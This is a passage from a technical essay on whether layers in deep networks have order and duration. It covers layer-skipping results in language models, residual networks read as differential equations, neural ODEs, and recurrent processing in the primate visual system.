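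Mistral-7B behaved much like Llama2-7B, but Pythia-6.9B was less robust, especially to changes in layer order. Skipping middle layers had similar effects in Llama2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. This fits an earlier observation in *Deja Vu* (2023) that the activations of large language models change only slowly from block to block, and that skipping a random quarter of the layers is not catastrophic.

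Order matters more in at least one other kind of network. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) reordered the learned layers of networks that make predictions from tables of data. Mean accuracy over 60 datasets fell from 0.806 to 0.650 when the layers were shuffled and to 0.682 when they were reversed. The learned order was more accurate than the shuffled order on 58 datasets and than the reversed order on 56. The outer layers may explain part of the difference from Llama2, since this experiment reversed all the layers, while Sun and colleagues left the layers at both ends in place.

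### Which layers build on earlier ones

Scores on benchmarks show whether a change did harm, but not which layers needed which. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked at this inside the network, mostly in Llama 3.1 70B on ten mathematical word problems. They skipped a layer and measured how much each later layer changed what it added to the stream:

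$$\frac{\lVert \Delta_l - \bar{\Delta}_l \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_l \rVert}$$

Here $\Delta_l$ is what layer l normally adds, and $\bar{\Delta}_l$ is what it adds when an earlier layer is missing. A value near zero means that layer l barely depended on the missing layer's output. They took the largest value over all tokens and prompts so that occasional dependence would still show up.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the network greatly changed what later layers computed, while skipping one in the second half changed it little but still affected the model's prediction. The late layers therefore mostly don't build on one another's results, almost as if they ran in parallel. Csordás and colleagues then skipped layers only at earlier tokens and looked for effects at later ones. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect there, apart from a few layers at the very top. Late layers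 seem mainly to adjust the probabilities for the next token, without computing results that later positions use.

They also expected harder problems to need more depth. If each step of a problem needs the result of the one before, later steps should happen in later layers. They found no sign of this, either in questions that take several facts to answer or in mathematics problems of increasing difficulty, with 20 examples at each level. In simple arithmetic, all the tokens of the problem stopped mattering at about the middle of the network, whichever step they belonged to.

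This finding is hard to reconcile with the two steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Part of the explanation may be that Lindsey and colleagues studied a different model, and that Csordás and colleagues describe their own result for two-step questions as less clear than the one for arithmetic. The findings are also compatible in principle, because a network could take several ordered steps within its first half and still use the same layers for easy and hard questions. Csordás and colleagues did not find that harder questions use more layers, which is a separate issue from whether the steps happen in order.

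Qwen 3 32B was an exception. Its early layers did not seem to build on each other's outputs at previous tokens. The model started to combine information across tokens only at about layer 40, where all the earlier computations mattered. Poor use of depth is nevertheless fairly common. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports it in Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including versions with extra training for reasoning. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) found that in 26 protein model variants, a subset of layers often did most of the useful computation while the rest made small refinements.

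### Little order, or a hidden one

These results could mean that the middle layers have little order to disturb. They could instead mean that the layers have an order but disrupting it does little visible damage, because the network holds the same information in several places or because later layers correct the error.

Redundancy can hide the order of a network's steps. If two layers both supply "Texas", the network still answers "Austin" after one is deleted, even though the answer depends on "Texas". The Dallas graph has a similar redundancy, since one route to "Austin" skips "Texas".

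Correction is easier to test. Lad and colleagues cite studies of self-repair, in which later components make up for an earlier one that researchers have removed. Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*, looked for self-repair in models over the course of training. ("Depth ordering" here means a ranking of blocks by how much the model needs them, not a change in the order they run.) By the end of training, bypassing one block changed the model's top choice for the next token in 13 percent of cases in OLMo-2 7B and 27 percent in OLMo-2 1B, averaged over all but the first and last blocks. In the much smaller Pythia-160M, the figure was 37 percent on a different text.

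Removing a block disturbs the stream in a particular direction. If later layers had learned to compensate for that block's absence, they should dampen a disturbance in that direction more than disturbances of similar size in other directions. Tao and colleagues tested this in Pythia-160M and OLMo-2 7B and did not find such targeted compensation. They did find some general damping. In Pythia, disturbances of matched relative size had about 9 percent less effect at the end of training than early on, although the weakest disturbances had a greater effect.

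The measurements in Llama 3.1 70B are also evidence against correction, the idea that later layers make up for a missing one. To do so, a late layer would have to change what it adds, but the layers in the second half of that network hardly changed what they added. Many tiny corrections could still add up, and nobody has run these tests on a model with shuffled layers. But correction now looks like the less likely explanation for most of the robustness in late layers.

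Averaging over tokens is more likely to hide a dependence on layer order. Most tokens are easy to predict, and many probably need no long chain of steps. If only 3 tokens in 100 depended on two layers running in the right order, swapping the layers could ruin all 3 predictions and still look almost harmless on average, because the other 97 would be unchanged. The benchmark results also suggest this, since performance drops most on tasks in which one step needs the result of another.

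The two readings therefore seem to hold for different parts of the network and different inputs. In GPT-2 and Pythia, the first layer has to come first. Early layers build on one another, at least in Llama. Many late layers have to come after the early ones but depend little on each other, so a group of them makes a more natural stage than any single layer. In between, adjacent layers can usually be swapped, although arithmetic and multi-step reasoning still depend on some layers coming before others. A trained network uses only some of the dependencies that its architecture permits, and which ones it uses probably varies with the text.

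## Residual networks as steps of a differential equation

Many layers of a deep network change the residual stream only slightly, so researchers often treat the network as an approximation to a continuous process. A differential equation describes such a process by giving the rate at which a state changes, normally over time. *Deep neural networks, generic universal interpolation, and controlled ODEs* (2019) treats depth as "the running time of a dynamical system". If that is right, the layers of a network may have durations after all.

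### Euler's method

An ordinary differential equation (ODE) for a state x has the form

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(x, t).$$

The function f gives the direction and speed of change at every state and every t. To follow the state on a computer, we can pretend that this speed stays constant for a short interval h, and then work out the speed again at the new state:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + h\, f(x_l, t_l).$$

This is Euler's method, and it has the same form as the update in a residual network. A residual layer adds a vector to the stream, and we can read that vector as a rate multiplied by a step length.

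The equation dx/dt = −x, starting from x = 1 and running for one unit of t, has the exact answer 1/e, or 0.368. With four steps of length 0.25, each step multiplies x by 0.75, so x goes from 1 to 0.75, 0.563, 0.422 and 0.316. With eight steps, each step multiplies x by 0.875, and x ends at 0.344. Doubling the number of steps roughly halves the error, from 0.051 to 0.024. If these were residual networks, the eight-layer one would follow the same curve more closely than the four-layer one, but it would not compute anything further.

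### Letting a solver choose the steps

*Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Chen, Rubanova and colleagues, 2018) replaced a stack of layers with the differential equation itself. In a *neural ODE*, a network computes f, and a standard program called a solver computes the final state. The solver estimates its error as it goes and chooses where to evaluate f. The user sets an error tolerance instead of a number of layers.

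The nearest equivalent to the number of layers is the number of times the solver evaluates f. It depends on the tolerance and the input, and in Chen and colleagues' experiments it also grew during training. They write that it is "not clear how to define the 'depth' of an ODE solution". On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, their neural ODE had an error of 0.42 percent with 220,000 parameters, compared with 0.41 percent for a residual network with 600,000.

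The time a forward pass takes is proportional to the number of evaluations. An input that needs 40 evaluations therefore takes about twice as long as one that needs 20, even though both go from t = 0 to t = 1. *Learning Differential Equations that are Easy to Solve* (2020) notes that neural ODEs are often slower than networks of fixed depth because users can't control how many steps the solver takes. (The solver always goes to the end of the interval, unlike networks that learn when to stop.)

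Training separates t from clock time even more clearly. To save memory, Chen and colleagues recover the intermediate states by solving the equation backwards from the output instead of storing them, so t decreases while clock time increases. In one experiment, the backward pass typically needed about 0.8 times as many evaluations as the forward pass. The original paper reported about half, which Chen and colleagues corrected after other researchers found a logging error in 2026.

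### Trajectories that cannot cross

A residual block can turn every number x into −x by adding −2x to it. No flow in one dimension can do this, where a *flow* is the continuous motion that a differential equation describes. The trajectory that starts at 1 would have to end at −1, and the one that starts at −1 would have to end at 1. Since both move continuously, they would have the same value at some t. From then on they would obey the same equation from the same state, so they would have to end in the same place. (This assumes that f doesn't change too abruptly with x, which the usual theory of neural ODEs also assumes.)

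*Embedding Capabilities of Neural ODEs* (2023) states this example for all x. *Augmented Neural ODEs* (2019) tried to train a neural ODE on the values 1 and −1, and the model sent every input to zero, the best compromise available. Simple classification can also fail. *On Neural Differential Equations* (2022) gives the example of separating 0 from −1 and ½ with a single threshold. A flow can't do this because it would have to move 0 past one of its neighbours.

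The residual block succeeds because its step is so long. It is a single Euler step of length 1 for the equation dx/dt = −2x, and shorter steps give a very different result:

| Steps over one unit of t | Final x as a multiple of the starting x |
|---|---|
| 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.063 |
| 8 | 0.100 |
| Exact flow | 0.135 |

The change of sign is an error as a solution of the differential equation, but it is what the block needs to do. *Augmented Neural ODEs* describes residual networks as ODE solutions with large errors that let the networks represent more functions.

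Adding a dimension makes it possible for a flow to take x to −x. If we place x on a horizontal axis and rotate the plane by half a turn, x reaches −x without meeting any other trajectory. *Approximation Capabilities of Neural ODEs and Invertible Residual Networks* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2019) proves that doubling the number of dimensions is enough for a flow to approximate any continuous map that has a continuous inverse. The residual stream of even a small language model has hundreds of dimensions, so the crossing problem probably doesn't limit what a flow could compute there. The problem does show that a residual network need not follow a flow in the space where its layers work.

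Great depth does not guarantee that a residual network approximates a differential equation either. Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, trained 300-layer networks on two simple functions. The network that learned x²/2 had smooth trajectories that did not cross, while the one that learned −x²/2 had jagged trajectories that crossed.

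Ott, Hennig and colleagues (2020), in *When are Neural ODE Solutions Proper ODEs?*, found the same problem in models built as differential equations. They trained neural ODEs with steps of a fixed length and then tested them with more accurate solvers, which shouldn't hurt a model that is a flow. On a synthetic task, a model trained with steps of 1/256 had smooth trajectories and kept its accuracy, but one trained with steps of 1/8 had trajectories that crossed. The second model's accuracy dropped sharply because its weights had adapted to the errors of the training solver.

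Tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10 gave a similar pattern. Below a critical step length, which differed between datasets, a better solver no longer made a difference. With the solver used in training, accuracy did not clearly depend on step length, so a good score is not enough to tell whether a model is a flow.

### Conditions for a continuous limit

A network approaches a flow as its number of layers L grows if its updates shrink in proportion to 1/L and its weights vary smoothly from layer to layer. If the updates did not shrink, adding layers would generally move the state further instead of tracing the same path in smaller steps. The weights must vary smoothly because a flow has a definite rate of change at each t, and if layers 50 and 51 do unrelated things, the rate between them is unclear.

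Sander and colleagues show with a small example that shrinking the layers' updates is not enough on its own. Each of N layers has one weight, alternately 1 and −1, and adds 1/N times the square of its weight to the state. Every layer therefore adds 1/N, and the network moves the state from 0 to 1. If we turn this into a flow by interpolating linearly between the weights, the square of the weight averages only 1/3. The flow then ends at 1/3, and the gap of 2/3 remains however many layers there are. If we interpolate between the updates instead, the flow ends at 1, so the layers alone don't determine which continuous process they are supposed to approximate.

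They also give a limit on the distance between a network's state and the flow:

$$\text{distance} \le \frac{e^{K}-1}{2K}\cdot\frac{C_N}{N}$$

K bounds how much the rate changes per unit change in the state, and C_N is the fastest the rate changes along the path. For dx/dt = −x both are 1, so the bound for four steps is 0.21, well above the actual error of 0.05. If neighbouring layers differ by a fixed amount, C_N grows in proportion to N, and the bound no longer shrinks as N grows.

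Training tends to preserve smoothness across layers, even though it adjusts each layer's weights separately, because neighbouring layers with similar weights and inputs receive similar gradients. Sander and colleagues prove this for linear layers, provided that the network's initial error is small. *Implicit regularization of deep residual networks towards neural ODEs* (Marion, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to nonlinear layers with a smooth activation function. If the network starts as a discretized ODE, it remains one for any finite amount of training. The result for unlimited training requires further conditions, including a width that grows with the number of training examples.

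Most networks instead start with weights that are random and independent from layer to layer. The effect of this randomness depends on the size of the updates. L independent random steps of size s typically add up to about s√L. If s is 1/L, the total is 0.1 for 100 layers and 0.01 for 10,000, so the random part shrinks toward zero as the network gets deeper. If s is 1/√L, the total stays near 1 at any depth, and the limit is a *stochastic* differential equation (SDE), in which the state is randomly perturbed all along its path.

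The first of these cases allows a flow without smooth weights. *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets* (2025) proves that, with updates of order 1/L and standard random starting weights, the training of networks converges to that of a "Neural Mean ODE" as they get deeper. The rate of change in this equation is an average over many possible weights at the same depth, so the weights don't have to vary smoothly from layer to layer. The theorem covers a fixed number of training steps. *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes* (2026) and *Infinite ResNets are Gaussian Mean ODEs* (2026) extend the error bounds to residual streams of increasing dimension, again for a limited amount of training.

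### What training does to image classifiers

These theorems assume a particular size for the updates, and training may produce a different one. Cohen, Cont and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Properties of Deep Residual Networks*, measured the weights of trained networks, the deepest of which had 10,321 layers. They found three kinds of behaviour:

- With tanh, a smooth activation function, the weights varied smoothly across layers after rescaling. The limit is an ODE, but its rate of change is linear in the state, unlike that of an ordinary neural ODE.
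- With ReLU, the weights had a smooth trend plus substantial noise, which suggests an SDE. When Cohen and colleagues removed the noise, the training loss rose about tenfold, so the noise was part of what the network had learned.
- In convolutional networks with 8 to 121 layers, trained on CIFAR-10, the largest weights hardly shrank with depth. Neither kind of equation fits these networks.

A follow-up, *Asymptotic Analysis of Deep Residual Networks* (2022), also concludes that the limit can be an ODE, an SDE or neither. The convolutional networks are the closest of the three to what people use in practice, so their failure to fit matters more than the success of the tanh networks.

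Marion and colleagues included the factor 1/L in convolutional networks and varied the starting weights. They judged by eye whether the trained weights were smooth.

| Activation function | Starting weights | Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Smooth after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (linear) | Same in every layer | 59.8% | Yes |
| None (linear) | Independent | 59.6% | No |
| GELU (smooth) | Same in every layer | 79.9% | Yes |
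| GELU (smooth) | Independent | 85.7% | No |
| ReLU | Same in every layer | 88.1% | No |
| ReLU | Independent | 88.4% | No |

With GELU, the smooth network was 5.8 percentage points less accurate, and the ReLU networks did best without being smooth. Someone choosing a network for its accuracy would therefore not choose one that follows a smooth ODE. The irregular networks might still approximate a mean ODE, but a plot of individual weights would not show this.

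Networks that reuse the same weights are closer to a flow. Sander and colleagues trained networks that used the same weights throughout each group of blocks, then copied those weights into deeper networks without retraining. Accuracy stayed above 94.5 percent on CIFAR-10 and at about 72 percent on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Adding layers apparently made the steps finer without changing the path much.

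This makes it hard to treat each layer as a stage of a mechanism. If a network closely follows a flow, the number of layers determines numerical precision, and doubling it would not add stages. The stages would have to be stretches of the path, and the boundaries between layers would not mark where those stretches begin or end.

### Transformers as flows

Attention links the paths of different tokens in a transformer, so mathematicians treat the tokens as interacting particles. *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (2026) describes the joint motion of all the tokens with coupled ODEs in a depth variable s, which runs from 0 to 1.

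Some of this work describes fast and slow phases, which sound like the rates that a list of layers lacks. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2025) shows that particles in a simplified model gather into several clusters, stay clustered over a long stretch of depth, and eventually merge into one. *A multiscale analysis of mean-field transformers in the moderate interaction regime* (Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi, 2025) finds a fast phase in which the particles collapse onto a low-dimensional space, an intermediate phase in which they form clusters, and a slow phase in which the clusters merge.

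The simplifications are drastic, however. *Quantifying Concentration Phenomena of Mean-Field Transformers in the Low-Temperature Regime* (2026) lists a single attention head, no MLPs, infinitely many layers and, in most of this literature, the same weights in every layer. Changing the assumption about weights can change the outcome. In *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers*, Fedorov, Sander and colleagues (2026) used random weights, like those of a network before training. The tokens in their model receive random kicks, and two tokens can settle at opposite points of a sphere instead of coming together.

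Models with a causal mask also need a condition on their weights to approach a single flow. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026) proves that they do so if their weights approach a definite function of depth as layers are added. Without this condition, the proof shows only that a network of each depth stays close to its own ODE, and the ODEs for different depths may be largely unrelated.

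Measurements on trained language models support part of the analogy. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) measured the angle by which each layer turns the residual stream in Pythia models of different depths. The first and last layers turned it by almost a right angle. The middle layers turned it much less, by an average angle roughly inversely proportional to the model's depth, as a flow would require. But successive updates pointed in only weakly related directions, whereas on a smooth path they would be almost parallel.

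Liu and colleagues also trained small networks on processes whose smoothness they could control. From the comparison, they conclude that most layers of language models act like an ensemble: each layer makes a similar contribution with a different error, and the errors partly cancel. Such an ensemble may still resemble a flow, because a mean ODE also describes the average effect of many noisy layers. The weak correlation is good evidence against a smooth path from one layer to the next, but not against a smooth average path.

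In *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear*, Quemy (2026) fitted an equation of motion directly to Pythia-160M. For each token in the vocabulary, Quemy averaged the network's states at the positions just before that token, which gave 25,268 paths of 13 states each. At full width, the step from one layer to the next was nearly linear for these averages, with a nonlinear share of about 3 percent. The share was 17 percent for individual states, so averaging over contexts hides much of what the layers do.

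Quemy then generated whole paths from a version of the fitted equation reduced to 16 dimensions. In the middle of the network, the generated paths were only about half as spread out as the real ones. The fitted equation also has separate coefficients for each of the 12 transitions, so it is closer to a list of 12 steps than to a single law of motion.

*Dynamic System Inspired Continuous Large Language Model for AI4Science Tasks* (2026) converts a trained language model to continuous depth. It keeps the trained weights but treats the update inside each block as a rate of change, which a solver can evaluate more or fewer times without changing the number of parameters. The conversion includes further training to adapt the weights to the solver, so it doesn't show that the original model was already following a flow.

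### Whether the variable t is time

Even a network that followed a flow perfectly would not get durations from it. Compare these two equations:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x \ \text{ for } 0 \le t \le 1, \qquad \frac{dx}{ds} = -2x \ \text{ for } 0 \le s \le \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The second equation has half the interval and twice the rate of the first. Both take x from 1 to 0.368 through the same states in the same order. With four Euler steps, the first equation has steps of 1/4 at rate −x and the second has steps of 1/8 at rate −2x, so each layer adds −0.25x in both cases. The two equations give exactly the same network because its weights determine only the product of the step length and the rate.

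The interval can also be stretched unevenly. If we replace t with any smoothly increasing function τ(s), the equation becomes

$$\frac{dx}{ds} = \tau'(s)\, f(x, \tau(s)),$$

and the path is again the same. We could assign nine tenths of the interval to the first layer and squeeze the rest into what remains. So neither the total duration nor the share that belongs to each layer is a fact about the network. Sander and colleagues and Marion and colleagues both let depth run from 0 to 1, so networks with 10 layers and 10,000 layers have the same length.

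*Dissecting Neural ODEs* (2020) includes a design in which a second network chooses the length of the interval for each input. Doubling the interval for an input has the same effect as keeping the interval fixed and doubling the rate, so the same computation can be described as either giving the input more time or moving it faster.

The simplified particle models are a partial exception. Their weights are the same at every depth, and stretching t unevenly would make the rate vary with depth. If we require a rate that doesn't vary with depth, we can choose only the unit of t, so it makes sense to ask whether the slow phase is ten times as long as the fast one. In a network built this way, a phase ten times as long would take up about ten times as many layers, though the time each layer takes would still depend on the chip. Ordinary transformers have different weights in every layer, so they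 don't have this natural scale.

The same equation can describe a process that does take time. If friction is the only force on a moving particle, its speed v obeys dv/dt = −γv, where γ measures the friction. With γ equal to 1 per second, the particle has 36.8 percent of its original speed after one second. Rewriting the equation in half-seconds changes only the unit, and a stopwatch will still show one second. If the friction doubled, the particle would reach the same speed in half a second. Similarly, doubling every rate in Goldbeter's model of the fruit fly's clock would preserve the sequence of concentrations but shorten the cycle from about 24 hours to 12.

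No such measurement could distinguish the two descriptions of the network. Timing the chip could not either, because both lead to the same calculations. Van Gelder and Port's claim that differential equations include time from the start therefore holds only if t already stands for time.

Even when training data come from a physical process, the network's t need not match the time of that process. In one of Ott and colleagues' tasks, a particle moves with friction through a landscape with three valleys, and the model has to predict from the particle's starting position and speed which valley it will end up in. The true equation of motion has a resting point in each valley that attracts the particle. The trained neural ODE had no such resting points and only moved the three classes into different regions, which was enough to get the right answers.

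In some neural ODEs, t stands for real time. Chen and colleagues designed one for observations at irregular intervals, as in medical records. The data include the time of each observation, so doubling the rate of change without changing those times would generally make the predictions wrong. But t here is time in the patient's illness, not computing time, and a solver might cover a month of the illness in a fraction of a second.

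## Feedforward and recurrent processing in the brain and in deep networks

A deep network's code sets the order of its operations, and the chip it runs on sets their timing. In a brain, researchers have to measure both, and they can do so separately. They have studied order and timing closely in the ventral stream, the series of areas that primates use to recognize objects. Signals from the eye reach the visual cortex at area V1 and continue through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), so the series resembles a stack of layers.

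### The first sweep and what follows it

In the first pass along this route, called the *feedforward sweep*, neurons in each area start to respond only about 10 milliseconds later than those in the area before, according to Panzeri, Rolls and Lavis (2001). Lamme and Roelfsema (2000) analysed such delays in *The distinct modes of vision offered by feedforward and recurrent processing* and concluded that the sweep quickly reaches many visual areas but does not alone determine how their neurons respond. In *recurrent processing*, connections within each area and feedback from higher areas to lower ones then change what the neurons are tuned to. Lamme and Roelfsema think that the sweep groups only those combinations of features for which the brain has fixed wiring, and that people often need recurrent processing before they consciously see an object.

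The brain has many connections that can support recurrent processing. In the ventral stream, every feedforward connection has at least one non-feedforward counterpart, according to *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition* (2025).

Because of these connections, we cannot infer when an area is active from its place in the series. *Two distinct modes of sensory processing observed in monkey primary visual cortex* (2001) reports that when monkeys fail to detect a conspicuous stimulus, V1's activity more than 100 milliseconds after the stimulus is weaker than usual. By that time, the sweep has normally reached IT. V1, the first cortical area in the series, therefore does some of its work on an image after the last area has begun to respond.

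It is less clear how much of vision needs this later phase. *Visual selective behavior can be triggered by a feed-forward process* (2003) concludes that feedback loops are not "mandatory" for visual processing. Its experiments also suggest that the loops kept a briefly shown stimulus active, so it affected behaviour for nearly 150 milliseconds after the sweep.

Timing also cannot cleanly separate feedforward from recurrent processing. Feedback can affect the area immediately below in as little as 10 milliseconds, according to *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions* (2014). If V1 responds at time 0, V2 at 10 milliseconds, V4 at 20 and IT at 30, feedback from V2 could reach V1 at 20, before the feedforward signal reaches IT. An early response is therefore not evidence against recurrence, although a late one is reasonable evidence for it.

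*Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes* (2018) shows that the timing of visual processing stages in people can change while their order stays the same. The researchers showed images in rapid succession and varied how long each one stayed on the screen. With shorter viewing times, the first peak of brain activity came earlier, but information about the object's category peaked later. The researchers attribute the longer interval between the two peaks to the additional recurrent processing needed when the first signal is cut short.

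*Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, a 2025 experiment, used electrical recordings from 31 people and brain scans from 27. Recurrence affected early visual cortex first and then the lateral occipital complex, a higher area involved in recognizing objects, where it shifted the activity from features of medium complexity to more complex ones.

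Because so much information flows in both directions, Gilbert asks whether it is reasonable to speak of a starting point for the flow. Sensory evidence shapes expectations, and expectations shape how the brain processes the evidence. The circadian clock raised the same difficulty for the definition of a mechanism. When researchers flash a picture at a waiting monkey, they can still take the flash as the start because it triggers the response they want to explain, but ordinary vision has no such starting event.

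### Unrolling a loop

A computation graph can't contain loops, so a recurrent network has a computation graph only for a fixed number of steps. *Unrolling* the network gives each part a separate node for each step. A layer that feeds back into itself for k steps becomes a stack of k layers with the same weights, and the stack computes the same function.

Liao and Poggio (2016), in *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex*, apply this to residual networks. Their recurrent system is

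$$h_t = h_{t-1} + K(h_{t-1}),$$

where $h_t$ is the activity of the layer at step t and K is the same operation every time. If K halves its input and the activity starts at 2, the activity goes to 3, 4.5 and 6.75. A residual network with three layers, each of which adds half of what it receives, gives exactly these numbers. An ordinary residual network has different weights in each layer, so it corresponds to a recurrent system whose operation changes at every step.

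Liao and Poggio asked how a brain with about half a dozen areas in its ventral stream could resemble networks with up to 1,202 layers. If each area processes its own output repeatedly, the brain computes in many more sequential steps than it has areas. They conjectured that very deep residual networks work well mainly because they approximate such recurrent computations.

To test this, they trained networks on CIFAR-10 with and without shared weights. The networks with shared weights kept most of their accuracy with far fewer parameters. A network of two layers connected in both directions, with shared weights, did better than residual networks that had more parameters and no shared weights. Its accuracy improved when they trained it to answer after more steps, from 2 up to 10.

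These results show that repeating one operation can be enough to classify small pictures, but not that ordinary deep networks work this way. Evidence from language models suggests that they don't, since replacing the middle layers of Llama2-7B with copies of a single layer soon reduced the model to guessing. Even Liao and Poggio's recurrent networks did not repeat exactly the same operation, because accuracy fell unless each step used its own statistics to rescale the activity.

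Liao and Poggio also convert steps into clock time. They allow 20 to 50 milliseconds per step, based on how long a layer of biological neurons takes to respond, so ten steps would take 200 to 500 milliseconds. But they write that useful information about an image reaches IT in about 100 milliseconds, which leaves room for only two to five steps. Their most accurate two-layer network would therefore be too slow to explain the fastest recognition, a conclusion that depends on the assumed neural response time as well as the step count.

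### Delays that change the result

Unrolling a network requires deciding which connections take time. Spoerer, Kietzmann and colleagues (2020) distinguish two conventions in *Recurrent neural networks can explain flexible trading of speed and accuracy*. In "engineering" time, feedforward connections take no time and recurrent ones take one step. In "biological" time, every connection takes one step. The two conventions give different computation graphs when a network has feedback from higher to lower areas.

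Suppose area A adds its own previous value and area B's previous value to a constant input of 1, and area B outputs twice A's value. Both areas start at 0. In engineering time B uses A's current value, and in biological time it uses A's previous one.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B in engineering time | 2 | 8 | 26 | 80 | 242 |
| B in biological time | 0 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 20 |

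The values 8 and 26 never occur in the lower row, however long the network runs, so it is not a delayed version of the upper row. The two cases have the same parts and connections and differ only in their delays.

In a feedforward pass on a chip, timing makes no difference to the result because each computation starts only once its inputs are ready. Neurons instead respond to whatever signals have arrived, so the relative speed of two routes can determine which signals meet. Timing can then be part of a mechanism's organization even on the demanding reading, which requires that different timing would change the phenomenon. The effect may disappear if the activity settles, because both conventions have the same steady states. Timing matters most when something uses the network's output before then, as an animal presumably must when it has to act quickly.

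### What the equivalence leaves out

Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Going in circles is the way forward*, argue that neuroscientists can't do without recurrence, even if every recurrent network that runs for a limited time has a feedforward equivalent. Their main reason is that the equivalent network may be impossible to build. It needs a separate copy of each connection for every step, so it may not fit inside a skull even when the recurrent network does. A brain would also have to grow all these copies and supply them with energy, and setting them up would take more information, either from genes or from experience.

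The recurrent network and its unrolled version also differ as mechanisms. Cutting a connection in the recurrent network changes every step that uses it, while cutting one in the unrolled network directly changes only one step. We can therefore distinguish the networks by intervening on them, even though they compute the same function. The difference is smaller on a GPU, which reuses its processors for every layer even in the unrolled network. The recurrent network saves memory on a GPU because the chip stores one set of weights instead of k.

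Another difference is that a recurrent network can keep running indefinitely, while an unrolled one has a fixed number of layers. van Bergen and Kriegeskorte give the example of a Kalman filter, which tracks a changing state, such as the position of a moving object. At each step it predicts the next state from the current one and corrects the prediction with a new observation. Because new observations keep coming, a feedforward network would need infinitely many layers to match the filter for all time. A finite one could only use observations from a limited stretch of the past.

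van Bergen and Kriegeskorte also write that the feedforward networks used in computer vision "do not have meaningful dynamics", because each unit turns its input into an output instantly. Real neurons respond gradually, since electric charges have to move and ion channels have to open. This would be true even of a brain without any loops. So recurrence is not what gives the brain's activities their durations. It lets the same parts act more than once, and each of those actions takes time because neurons do.

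However, a deep network can be converted into a smaller recurrent one only if some operation is worth repeating. If every layer has to perform a different operation, the brain would also need different parts for those operations.

### Images that take monkeys longer

Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical*, looked for images on which recurrence might matter. They showed 88 people and two monkeys 1,320 images of ten kinds of object and asked which of two objects had been in each image. The monkeys saw each image for a tenth of a second. AlexNet, a feedforward network, was given the same task. The primates did much better than the network on 266 "challenge" images and about as well on 149 "control" images.

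The researchers then recorded from 424 sites in the monkeys' IT. For every 10 milliseconds of activity, they trained simple classifiers to identify the object and noted when the classifiers became as accurate as the monkeys. This *solution time* had a median of 115 milliseconds for control images and 145 for challenge images. Reaction times also differed, by about 12 milliseconds in monkeys and 25 in people.

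The delay must have arisen after the signal reached IT, since IT began responding to both kinds of image at almost the same time, with a difference of 0.17 milliseconds. V4, which feeds IT, also showed no significant difference in when it began responding. Some challenge images produced faster first responses than average but still had solution times of about 200 milliseconds.

AlexNet-style networks were also worse at predicting the later activity. They accounted for about half the variance in IT's first responses to the images, but less than 20 percent between 150 and 200 milliseconds. Much deeper feedforward networks predicted the late responses better, and so did shallower recurrent networks. Kar and colleagues take this to mean that extra layers and recurrence can do the same job.

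This makes the result good evidence that challenge images need more processing steps, but weaker evidence that those steps are recurrent. Thirty milliseconds is long enough for signals to cross about three more areas, so a longer one-way route might also explain the delay. A later experiment makes recurrence more likely. When researchers used a drug to inactivate part of the prefrontal cortex, which lies outside the ventral stream, IT's activity after 150 milliseconds carried poorer information about the objects. The monkeys also did worse on the images for which this information appears late in IT.

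Recordings from people support the same conclusion. Kietzmann and colleagues compared feedforward and recurrent models with human brain activity during vision. In a summary quoted by MindBlog (2019), they report that only recurrent models could account for how representations in several brain regions changed over time. This doesn't rule out every feedforward model, because an unrolled copy of a successful recurrent model would make the same predictions. Feedforward models probably fail when each brain region corresponds to one layer, because a layer has a single state for each image, while a region passes through many.

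### Predicting human reaction times

Spoerer and colleagues tested whether recurrent networks also take longer over images that people find hard. Their network ran for up to eight steps and gave a set of probabilities after each one. It stopped when the *entropy* of the probabilities, a measure of uncertainty, fell below a threshold. For a choice between two categories,

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

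This is 1 when both categories have a probability of 0.5, about 0.47 when one has 0.9, and about 0.08 when one has 0.99. A lower threshold makes the network run longer on average and usually makes it more accurate. The number of steps before it stops serves as its reaction time.

The recurrent network correctly classified 64.4 percent of ImageNet photographs, compared with 62.7 percent for a deeper feedforward network with the same number of parameters. To test the reaction times, the researchers had 20 people sort 96 pictures into animate and inanimate things as quickly as they could. They let feedforward networks stop early too by adding outputs partway through the layers.

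The most informative comparison was between the recurrent network and an unrolled version of it. The unrolled version had the same computation graph and the same eight outputs, but its weights could differ from step to step, which gave it 212.7 million parameters instead of 28.9 million. It classified photographs more accurately but predicted human reaction times less well. Spoerer and colleagues suggest that reusing the same connections may be important for explaining how long people take.

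That reading is reasonable, but the experiment does not compare recurrence with unrolling as such. An unrolled copy with the *same* weights at every step would give the same probabilities and stop at the same step, so it would predict reaction times equally well. It mattered that, during training, one set of connections had to serve at every step. The experiment also shows that two networks with the same dependency order can differ in how well they match human timing, because the order does not determine how quickly a network reaches a confident classification of a particular picture.

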